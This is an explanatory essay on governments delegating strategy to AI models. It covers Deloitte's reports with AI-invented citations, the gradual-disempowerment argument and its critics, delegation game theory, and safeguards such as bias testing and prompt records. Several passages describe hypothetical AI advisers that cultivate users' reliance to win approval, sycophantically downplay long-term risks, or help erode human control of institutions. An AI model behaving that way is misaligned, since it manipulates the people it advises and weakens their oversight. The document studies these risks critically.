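Ministries have a good argument for keeping some prompts secret. An analyst who expects to see her prompts in a newspaper may avoid asking a model for the best case against the port the minister favors. She may also move the conversation to her own phone, leaving the ministry with an even poorer record. But if nobody outside the ministry can ever see the prompts, a committee has to rely on the ministry's own account of how it reached its decision.

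### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its system for penalizing jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended and how to improve it. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

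*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how an outsider found the errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He concluded that either an AI system had invented it or it was "the world's best kept secret". Rudge alerted journalists, and on August 22 the Australian Financial Review sent questions to the department.

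The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released the journalist's questions and its own letters to Deloitte under freedom-of-information law. In the questions, the journalist listed two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, an apparently nonexistent article attributed to Carolyn Adams, and an article by Terry Carney cited with the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte cited Carney's article in support of design principles for the system, but the real article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

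Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used generative AI to shorten its summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. According to the letter, the team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologized in a letter from its chief executive, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

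Deloitte had also told the finance department that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, wrote that Deloitte had apologized for the errors but had never told her department that generative AI had caused them. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement and repay the final installment of A$97,587.11.

Deloitte refunded about 22% of the contract, so Australian taxpayers still paid roughly A$342,000. CFO Dive confirmed the repayment with the department. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, said Deloitte should have refunded the whole fee.

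Most of the other consequences are hard to verify. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) cited an unnamed source who said the partner responsible was retiring from the firm. The employment department's secretary told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff but did not know how many. In December 2025, the government was still reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

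The public therefore learned who had produced the report, senators and officials questioned those involved, and the firm lost some money. The reasons behind the report are less clear. Deloitte sent the department a corrected version in late September and maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The department published that version in early October and described the changes on its website as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

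In a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had replaced single invented references with as many as eight new ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not come from any particular source. His suspicion is reasonable, but the new references don't prove it, because a consultant can know something from experience and look for references afterward.

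Deloitte's list of changes also mentions a new disclosure about the approved tool for analyzing code, but none about using AI on the citations, which had caused the trouble.

If the report had been skewed but accurate, Rudge probably would not have questioned it and the department probably would not have demanded repayment. Rudge became suspicious because the report cited a book that did not exist. If a model had selected only real articles that favored one kind of reform, every reference would have passed his check. The department demanded repayment because the references were faulty and because Deloitte had not followed its own policy about telling clients when it used AI. It would have had neither reason if the references had been real and Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI.

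Other experts could still have criticized a skewed report, but Deloitte could have defended its selection as professional judgment. The released documents contain no evidence that AI skewed the actual recommendations, and human consultants can write one-sided reports without AI.

Similar errors have since appeared in a report closer to strategy. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 to study the costs and benefits of merging three universities. This time Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread. Critics still found invented references, which were first pointed out on Reddit. Guardian Australia then found that the report gave the sum of two costs as A$399 million when it was A$659 million. The state wants its money back, but said it had been told that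 the errors did not change the findings.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that the report cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. The news site The Independent exposed the citations, and the province added safeguards to its contract templates in January 2026, according to Canadian Accountant.

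The Independent then found internal emails showing that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to its investigation. Brake (2026) also reported in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that a watchdog had no power to examine the firm's conduct. A government that has paid for a report and begun to act on it has its own reasons to defend the findings, so it may be poorly placed to question the consultant.

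Outsiders found the errors in all three cases because the governments had published the reports. Much of the advice ministers receive never becomes public. If a confidential ports memo cited an invented study, only the memo's few readers could catch the error, and they might have asked the same model to summarize the memo.

### Citizens' sense of control

People may care about who controls government decisions even when the decisions are good. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each participant read three descriptions of how government handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some, human officials did the work, and in others, AI did routine tasks with clear benefits. A third kind described the same benefits but added a warning that government could become dependent on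 AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

Participants then rated their trust in government and their agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The purely positive descriptions of AI raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71 compared with the descriptions of human officials, but they also increased the sense of lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

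The warnings had much larger effects. The average sense of lost control was 4.14 when humans did the work, slightly above the middle of the scale. It rose to 5.43 with the warnings about dependency and opacity, and to 5.36 with the one about challenging decisions. Trust fell below its level for human officials in all three cases, and about two thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

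Some of this is unsurprising, since the researchers told people about a serious problem and then asked how they felt. A warning about unaccountable human officials might also have made people feel less in control, but the experiment did not test one. The small increase after the purely positive descriptions is therefore more informative.

The experiment also covered decisions about individual cases, not strategy. A citizen whose welfare claim fails knows that a decision has affected her and may want to appeal. Most people would not know that a model had drawn up the shortlist for a ports plan, so they would have no reason to feel less in control, even if neither they nor the minister had any say over which options it included.

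## The argument that delegation gradually disempowers people

A later minister can correct a ports plan that left out a rail link. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that nobody could correct. They argue that many small handovers to AI, each sensible at the time, could leave people without influence over the institutions they depend on. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and no person has to plan it. Their six claims reduce to five steps:

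1. Governments, markets and other institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labor, judgment and consent.
2. AI systems that can do the same work weaken that need.
3. Competition rewards organizations that delegate to AI and penalizes those that hold back.
4. When people lose influence in the economy, in culture or in the state, they become more likely to lose it in the other two.
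5. If this goes on long enough, people cannot win their influence back.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A ministry that wants to expand a port needs dockworkers to run it, taxpayers to fund it and officials to write the case for it, and any of them can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Automated cranes could replace the dockworkers, taxes on AI profits could replace the taxpayers' money, and a language model could replace the officials.

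In the milder version of disempowerment, people are richer and safer than before and still vote. Politicians formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford basic goods. The paper supports its argument with history and economic reasoning but gives no dates or probability.

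### How strategy formation affects further delegation

A strategy often determines how much an institution delegates next, because it sets budgets, staffing and what to automate. Most other delegated work has no such effect. Software that schedules a port's cranes, for example, does not determine whether the port buys more software.

Suppose the transport ministry employs 20 port analysts, and each new plan it drafts with a model recommends cutting a quarter of the remaining analysts to save money. After three rounds of cuts, about eight analysts remain (20 × 0.75³). Each cut might be reasonable, given how well the model was performing at the time, but it also leaves fewer people who know enough about ports to challenge the next plan. Models' tendency to recommend AI could add to this loss of expertise, although advising a student to learn about AI is very different from advising a ministry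 to dismiss its experts.

In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI models, the chief strategy officer of one of two dominant AI platforms must decide whether to phase in automation with job guarantees or automate fully as fast as possible. If such an officer asked a model what to do, the model would be advising on how much work to take away from people.

Having a person work with the model does not necessarily prevent the loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, such work will spread even though every team includes a person. The study also stresses that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself, so evidence that officials often accept a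 model's advice does not show that they have lost control.

### A game between two rivals

Suppose two port companies use AI to draft their strategies. Each can either adopt the drafts unread or pay people to review them first. Review takes time and money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that does not. The table shows what each company gains, with the first company's figure first.

| | Second company reviews | Second company delegates |
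|---|---|---|
| **First company reviews** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First company delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first company does better by delegating, whatever the second does. If the second reviews, the first gets 4 by delegating and 3 by reviewing. If the second delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating and 1 by reviewing. The second company faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two platforms in *GT-HarmBench* are in one too.

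These figures leave out the errors that reviewers would have caught. Suppose those errors lower the payoff of each company that delegates by 2. A company that delegates alone then gets 2 instead of 4, and if both delegate, each gets 0. A company now gets more by reviewing whether its rival reviews (3 instead of 2) or delegates (1 instead of 0), so both will review even if no law requires it.

Skipping review always gains a company 1 before errors, so it will delegate if it expects to lose less than that from errors. Its own loss may be much smaller than the total loss. If a company's errors cause a loss of 2 and it bears only a quarter, it loses 0.5 and still delegates, while taxpayers, workers or residents lose the other 1.5. If both companies do this, they get 1.5 each and outsiders lose 3, so the total gain is zero, compared with 6 if both had reviewed.

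Delay has a similar effect. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year counts errors that will cost 2 in eight years as 0.93 today, so it delegates. A ministry that uses a rate of 3.5% counts them as 1.52, so it reviews. A minister who expects to leave office in three years might not count them at all.

Rivals can sometimes escape the dilemma if they face each other repeatedly. The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, makes this point about the few governments and companies that lead in AI. Suppose both companies agree to review, and each threatens to delegate forever if the other breaks the agreement. With the original figures, a company that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as breaking it if each round counts at least half as much as the one before.

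However, each company has to know what the other is doing. An outsider can count a rival's ships but can't easily tell whether its directors read a strategy before approving it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to become uncompetitive, but they cite no comparison of similar companies with and without it. There is better evidence that organizations feel pressure to adopt AI than that they benefit from delegating to it. British defense leaders, for example, have told staff that the country must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. Human review might also take more effort than it is worth in some tasks, such as the Kickstarter forecasts, where adding people did not improve on the best model.

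The game fits a ministry less well than a company. A transport ministry has no domestic rival that could take over the country's ports if it moves slowly. Governments do compete with each other, especially in defense, but a breakwater takes years to build, so a few weeks of review would make little difference. Competition is therefore more likely to lead organizations to adopt strategies without review in fast markets and military crises than in infrastructure planning.

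### Self-reinforcing dependence

An institution may also delegate more because it has already delegated a lot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen. AI first writes emails, then manages projects, then runs supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace, organizations need more AI to keep up. Eventually they can't remove it without risking collapse, and people no longer have the skills to take over. Armed forces that depend on AI can't give it up either, because that would give rivals an advantage.

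Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which a country cannot switch off without immense harm. The comparison supports their point about dependence but weakens their point about control, because people depend completely on electricity yet still decide where to build power stations and what to charge. A ministry could depend on a model to process its traffic data and still choose its own ports. It would lose control only if it also depended on the model to set its goals, or could no longer tell when the model was wrong.

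Even reliance that grows with use can level off. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose adviser can only talk. Reliance is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice, and it changes after each exchange:

next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + g × (1 − reliance)

If advice builds reliance at a constant rate g and reliance fades at a constant rate d, the share of the time a person follows the advice settles at g/(g + d). When both rates are 10%, she ends up following it half the time. When g is 10% but d is only 1%, she ends up following it about 91% of the time. Researchers have not studied officials for long enough to know which figure is closer to what happens in practice.

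An adviser might also try to raise g. Oberman shows that an adviser rewarded for approval after every exchange does best by cultivating reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, this strategy works best in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. The result describes an idealized adviser and was not observed in a real model.

Delegation also changes what people learn. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that people who hand over a task lose a chance to practice it. The ports official who no longer summarizes studies may forget how, but she might use the time to learn where the model tends to fail. In one of the paper's examples, two people trained in different ways are both right 68% of the time without AI, but they differ in how many of the AI's failures they can catch, so one could be an excellent reviewer and the other nearly useless.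 A ministry that tests only how well its staff work without AI would miss this difference.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a political reason for dependence on AI to grow. "AGI" here means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden problems, and Sahoo expects AI-driven media to make it worse. Ministries would devote their money and best analysts to emergencies until nobody was left who could plan ahead, and involving people at all would then seem wasteful. The AI systems would keep pursuing the values people held when they set the systems' goals, even after the public's values had changed.

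This could happen to the ports ministry, because queues at the large port make the news while the slow loss of people who understand ports goes unreported. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions. These figures come from equations that Sahoo wrote, not from data on real institutions, so they are not forecasts.

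The prediction that old values will become locked in is also doubtful for today's systems. Developers replace their models often, and an official can change a prompt in a minute. A ministry's printed guidance on how to compare ports may stay in use much longer than the model that applies it.

### Whether people have influence because institutions need them

The best historical evidence for this premise comes from rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. The opposite happens when a state needs its people, as in South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education because they needed skilled workers. That investment later helped them become democracies.

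Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs people to teach, police and run the oil industry, so it is not a test of what happens when a state needs almost nobody. No country has been in that position, so the extreme version of the argument is hard to judge either way.

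People can also have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their votes. Pensioners' working relatives may be part of the reason, since a government that abandoned the old would anger the people it taxes. If nobody worked, pensioners would lose that protection but could still vote.

Across the economy, there is little sign so far that institutions need people less. Kulveit and colleagues report that labor's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could replace nearly all mental work instead of a few narrow tasks. Strategic advice may be among the first kinds of work it replaces, since AI systems already match good human forecasters on many questions. Institutions could therefore stop needing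 analysts long before they stop needing electricians.

### Votes, courts and property

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes the claim that losing jobs would mean losing power. If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the owners of the machines, who are people. They could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems were allowed to keep. On this view, the likely result is extreme power for a few people, not a loss of power for everyone.

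For most citizens, it might make little difference whether powerful institutions are directed by a few people or by no one. A dockworker without a wage, savings or political influence gains little from knowing that a human owns the port. But the difference affects which remedies could work, because laws against monopolies and corruption can restrain powerful people, while it is less clear what would restrain an institution that no person directs.

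Owners would also depend more on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if the government takes her shares or a court refuses to protect them. The law would still require the government to respect property, but owners would have less power to make it comply.

The same doubt applies to elections. A British law needs the monarch's assent, but this is now ceremonial, because Parliament and the government decide what the law contains. A minister who signs whatever strategy her department's model recommends could end up in the monarch's position. However, English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it, rather than gradually delegating it away. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II was driven from the throne.

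AI could also give voters more influence. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on crowds and collective behavior, describes models in which AI delegates vote on behalf of people who would otherwise stay home. In these models, influence was spread more equally, minorities got what they wanted more often, and the results matched those of full turnout. This does not show that a real delegate would correctly identify what its voter wants. An assistant that nudges people toward its own views could make turnout look higher while making voters less independent.

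Simpler uses of AI may help sooner. Residents who oppose the large port could have a model read a 2,000-page planning application and find its weakest claims, work they could never have afforded to hire a lawyer to do. Weak institutions, such as small port authorities, could benefit in the same way. But the ministry can also use AI to answer every objection within minutes. Influence is relative, so the residents gain only if AI helps them more than it helps the ministry. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, so both sides agree that AI might help but disagree about whether people will get such delegates by default.

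### Whether AI advisers would warn people

Leaders could find out whether they were losing control by asking AI systems, if those systems were honest and capable. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the people who run the leading governments and AI companies would want to know, would hear the truth and would have every reason to act on it. The post therefore finds Kulveit and colleagues' scenario much more plausible if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users or developers don't share. Its rough guess is that a complete loss of human power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or a few people gaining extreme power.

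A warning helps only if the person who hears it can act on it. In the delegation game, both companies know from the table that they would be better off if both reviewed, but each delegates because it does better by not reviewing. An honest adviser who told them this would not change their decision, so the adviser would have to help them reach an agreement and check that both kept it.

Leaders might also choose advisers that do not warn them. The post ends with the strongest case it can make for the argument it criticizes, in which people prefer AI systems that downplay the long-term risks. They also adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and dismiss studies showing that their favorite systems are less truthful. The post concludes that this version is more convincing than expected. Sycophancy makes this scenario easier to imagine, although Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic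 advice seldom made people more extreme.

A ministry's AI adviser might also follow the ministry's rules perfectly and still help it grow at the expense of voters, or even of the minister. Whether this counts as misalignment depends partly on what "aligned" means. If an aligned model is one that does what its developer and deployer want, aligned models could still contribute to gradual disempowerment. They could not if alignment means protecting the long-term interests of everyone affected, but that standard is far harder to meet.

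People who accept every factual claim in the argument could still disagree about whether the result would be bad. The post points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a wiser, well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If a model reliably chose better ports than ministers did, fewer towns would decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of influence a harm even if living standards do not fall, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward goals it had chosen. Better evidence about AI cannot settle this disagreement. But even people who care only about results have a reason to keep the ability to overrule a model, because nobody can confirm that it will serve people well for decades until it has done so.

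### Feedback and resistance

When people lose influence in one part of society, they can lose it in others too. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules and on advertising that makes automation popular, as tobacco companies once did to protect cigarette sales. Kulveit and colleagues warn that remedies can also move the problem from one area to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can live without wages, but they then rely on a government that doesn't need their taxes.

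How much influence people lose depends on the strength of the feedback. If each unit of influence lost in one area causes a loss of half a unit in another, an initial loss of one unit grows to a total of two (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each unit causes a further loss of 0.9, the total is ten, and if it causes a loss of 1 or more, people keep losing influence until they have none. If lost jobs instead lead voters to demand protection, the feedback is negative and people win back some influence. Nobody has estimated the strength of this feedback for any country.

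*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse, when people also interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, activists have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

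These examples make a smooth decline less likely, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers won limits on AI, but they had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Their success therefore partly supports the claim that people have influence because institutions need them. A strike by people whose work AI could fully replace would better test whether resistance can succeed.

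People also can't resist what they don't notice. A dockworker knows when a machine has taken her job, but hardly anyone knows when a model has left a rail link off a shortlist. If they knew, they might object, as most people in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment did after reading warnings about AI in government. Delegating strategy could therefore meet less resistance than delegating labor while it goes unnoticed, but provoke a sudden backlash once a scandal reveals it.

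Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protections for workers, China's government controls both AI companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. If people kept more influence in one country, others could copy its approach. Kulveit and colleagues fear instead that cautious countries would fall behind, and that people would have the least influence in the most powerful economies. Who is right depends on how far behind cautious countries would fall, and neither paper estimates that.

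### Taking decisions back

Governments have long delegated decisions to central banks, consultants and private contractors. Many of these handovers could be reversed, and some were. Britain's government gave much of the supervision of offenders in England and Wales to private companies in 2014 and took it back in 2021. The companies' staff could move into the public service and keep doing the work, so the government did not have to train thousands of people from scratch. If a government delegated such work to an AI model and the developer withdrew the model or raised its price, the government could not rehire the lost skills in the same way, and the officials who used to do the work might have retired.

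Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. They describe a sequence in which people transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, then lose every realistic way to restore it. Only the last step makes the disempowerment permanent, and each step needs its own evidence. People who have delegated a great deal may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

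By this standard, the ports ministry has not permanently lost control even if a model wrote its whole plan. The minister can cancel the contract, parliament can change the rules, and port engineers still know how the ports work. Control becomes harder to regain as these options disappear. If the ministry loses a tenth of its remaining port experts each year and replaces none, 35% are left after ten years and 12% after twenty. If a new expert takes ten years to train, a minister who starts rebuilding the team will probably have left office before it is ready.

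*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) suggests that society might also stop wanting people to take decisions back from AI. It compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of a person it considers incapable. Once institutions regard AI as smarter and faster than people, they may treat human judgment as a risk. Ordinary caution could produce a weaker version of this. An official might follow the model even when she has good reasons not to, because she can blame it if the decision turns out badly, but will have to explain herself if she overrules it and is wrong.

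Slow change gives people time to respond, so *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* treats the problem as less urgent than a sudden seizure of power. People would understand the problem better as it developed, and would have better AI to help them. This is reassuring only if they recognize the change while they can still act. Decades of warnings about climate change led to some action, but much less than many scientists thought necessary.

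### Evidence for and against each step

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and AI's role in forming policy. The table applies this idea to each step of their argument.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments reduce citizens' rights or services after they stop relying on their taxes | Governments keep both for decades without relying on those taxes |
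| AI weakens the need for people | Labor's share of income falls for many years, and strikes lose their effect | The share stays near 60% although AI can do most work |
| Competition rewards delegation | Companies that stop reviewing AI strategies outperform similar ones that continue, even after counting errors | Their errors cost them more than they save |
| Losses reinforce one another | Job losses lead to laws that make it easier to replace people | Job losses lead to laws that restore people's influence |
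| People cannot reverse the loss | Institutions try to take decisions back and fail | They succeed at a cost they can afford |

The evidence is strongest for the first claim, although that evidence comes from oil states, not AI. The reasoning behind the claim about competition is clear, but in the delegation game, a modest change in who bears the consequences of errors reverses the result. The claim that the loss would be irreversible has the least support, and the case for treating the problem as an existential risk depends on that claim. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the likelihood of these scenarios as very uncertain and hard to separate from the risk that AI systems will seek power themselves.

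Some of the proposed measures would work poorly for strategy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them, but laws were often hard to read before anyone used AI to write them. A count of decisions made mainly by AI would probably leave out the ports plan, because a minister signed it. To tell whether she still had influence, researchers would need to know how often she and her officials changed the model's recommendation for reasons of their own, and whether they could have written a plan without it.

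## Which safeguards work

A ministry can try to keep control of its strategy by changing when it consults a model, how it questions the answers, who checks the draft and what it records. Experiments show that some of these safeguards change what people or models do, but there is much less evidence that any of them leads to a better strategy. Most also take up the staff time that the ministry hoped to save.

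### Before anyone consults a model

An official who starts by asking a model may never think of the options it leaves out. To guard against this, she can first write down how she sees the problem, which options she would consider and which port she prefers. Suppose she would overlook the option of a rail link 30% of the time and the model would overlook it 40% of the time. If they make their lists independently and she combines them, the rail link is missing only 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). If she just reads the model's list and adds nothing, the rail link is missing 40% of the time.

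In *Generative AI rollout in government*, Sturdy and Dobson give similar advice to the British officials they train. Both are former senior civil servants who noticed that trainees increasingly started with AI tools by default. They tell officials to think a problem through alone or with a team, draft the minister's briefing without AI, and only then have a model test it or suggest alternatives. An official who can't explain the plan without AI will struggle when the minister questions her.

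They base this on experience, not an experiment. The pension savers in South Korea had all chosen a portfolio before they saw AI advice, and most still moved toward that advice. Writing down a view first therefore doesn't prevent deference, but it lets the ministry see how far the official moved. It takes a few hours per plan, and people who have committed themselves on paper may reject good advice. Writing down several options, and what would change the official's mind, might reduce that risk.

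People can also reserve some steps for themselves, especially setting the goals and making the final ranking. This is meant to keep a model from making value judgments that nobody notices. Suppose a minister is choosing between two ports, and a model scores the large one 8 for cost and 3 for regional jobs, and the small one 5 and 7. The large port wins if cost gets more than 57% of the weight. If the model proposes 60%, it has in effect chosen the large port, so the minister should set the weights before she sees the scores.

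Reserving some steps for people leaves a large gap, because a model may still have drawn up the shortlist. It could also make decisions worse on tasks where the model is more accurate than people, as in the Kickstarter forecasts. No experiment seems to compare strategies made with and without this safeguard.

People also need the knowledge to do the reserved work well. The Institute for Government suggests keeping some basic tasks, such as gathering evidence, for junior officials so that they learn a subject, though it accepts that this is less efficient. Alternatively, senior officials could teach juniors, as happens in law firms, or juniors could work in frontline services first. The institute would start by reserving these basic tasks for juniors and pilot the other ideas.

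One safeguard is to test models' default preferences before buying one. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* summarizes the Washington think tank's 400-scenario foreign policy benchmark and recommends that governments routinely run such tests before deploying models.

The ports ministry could write 100 cases, with port experts favoring the large port in half of them. If a model chose the large port in 70, it would almost certainly be biased toward large ports, since choosing by coin flip would give a count of at least 70 in about one in 25,000 tests. With 20 cases, choosing by coin flip would give the large port at least 14 times in about 6% of tests, so a small test could easily mislead the ministry.

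The test would mainly take up experts' time, and the ministry would have to repeat it whenever the developer updated the model. It would also have to keep the cases secret so that developers could not train models on them. The benchmarks show that models differ, but not that governments that test them make better decisions. The results also may not apply to other subjects. For example, Claude's caution in nuclear crises did not carry over to arms control.

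CSIS also recommends tailoring models to a country's strategic priorities. This could remove an unwanted bias, but a model tuned to a minister's preferences would be less likely to point out her mistakes.

### Questioning the answer

Asking several models and pooling their answers targets random errors and the quirks of a single model. Pooling made AI rankings of business models more like those of human experts, so there is some evidence for it on a strategic task. How much it helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If n models are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then:

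typical error of the average = typical error of one model × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If five models made independent errors (r = 0), averaging their traffic forecasts would cut the typical error by 55%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging would cut it by only 18%, and even averaging a thousand models would cut it by no more than 23%. The computing costs little, so the main burden is the time people spend comparing answers.

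*Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, the federal AI guidelines from Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), note that using different systems in parallel can help reveal errors and distortions. Finding such problems is a better reason to consult five models than averaging their answers is. If four models recommend building a large port and the fifth warns that a blocked shipping route would ruin it, averaging would hide the fifth answer, which is the most useful one.

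AlgorithmWatch supports asking each question in several ways, because officials can't predict how a change of wording will affect the answer. It cites research in which even asking chatbots to be more concise led to more inaccuracies.

Reversing the order of the options is among the easiest checks. If the model recommends whichever port comes first, its answer will change when the official swaps them. In the nuclear benchmark, order hardly mattered in crises, so the check will often find nothing. It also can't detect a preference for large ports that doesn't depend on order.

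The official can ask the model to argue for the smaller ports. In the business studies, however, asking for pros and cons had little effect on what models recommended, and one model often ignored instructions to argue for an unfashionable strategy. If the model does comply, the official still has to decide which of two fluent cases is right. The exercise is most useful if it raises a fact she can check, such as the price of a rail link.

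### Checking the draft

Colleagues can notice omissions and question an official's confidence. Discussion with peers improved executives' forecasts in the Nvidia experiment, though they were forecasting only one share price. For a ports plan, the director would do better to ask people who know different things, such as a crane operator and a rail planner, for their ideas before they read the model's draft.

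Such a meeting takes several people an afternoon and achieves little if they all consulted the same model beforehand. AlgorithmWatch points out that apparent agreement among officials may only reflect similar answers to similar prompts. A reviewer who reads one memo at a time can't see this, so someone has to compare memos across the ministry.

Warnings about bias are easy to add, but they had almost no effect in the writing experiments. Labeling a document only as AI-assisted is little better. AlgorithmWatch's own review has a more useful note, which describes how each author used AI. Michele Loi used it for research, argument and writing, while Oliver Marsh used it only at the end to look for problems and omissions. Marsh also had the final say in disputes. With a similar note on a ports memo, the minister would know which parts to question.

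Rewarding reviewers for catching errors is meant to stop them from signing drafts they haven't read. In the puzzle experiments, rewards combined with instant feedback helped people reject wrong answers. A ministry could plant errors in some drafts, such as a doubled traffic forecast or a missing option, and reward reviewers who find them. Airport security software similarly inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

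Planted errors would also help the ministry estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they catch about 60%. If they also find six real errors, there were probably about ten (6/0.6), so about four remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for a missing rail link. The ministry would also have to remove every planted error before the minister saw the plan.

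### Keeping a record

A record of prompts and rejected options is meant to address the accountability gap. For the ports plan, the file would hold the analyst's question, the name of the model, its full list of options, and who removed each rejected option and why. A committee could then see whether the model's list left out rail or the director removed it.

Germany is an example of what happens without such a rule. In June 2026, the newspaper Die Zeit reported that AI had written at least one of digital minister Karsten Wildberger's speeches entirely and probably passages of others, including four speeches to parliament. Members of the Left Party asked which prompts had produced them and what the ministry had filed. The government's reply, published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (2026), described prompts and the extent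 of AI use as usually "interim results" of internal work and said that it held no further information. The case concerned speeches rather than strategy, but a ports ministry that treated its prompts the same way could not explain why its strategy left out rail.

Storing records of AI use is cheap, but they will omit the outside tools that Mikalef and colleagues describe unless the official tool is good enough that staff prefer it. AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behavior or just creates paperwork, and nobody seems to have tested this. If an auditor read the files for a few randomly chosen plans each year, officials would at least have a reason to keep proper records.

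### What official guidance requires

The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) tells officials to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". People must validate high-risk decisions that AI influences, each project should have a named senior owner, and users must take responsibility for the outputs they use. Central departments must also publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. Such a record could show the public that the ministry has an AI assistant, but not what the assistant recommended about ports. A shorter UK Government list of principles, online in July 2026, invites staff to share their prompts to spread good practice rather than to document decisions.

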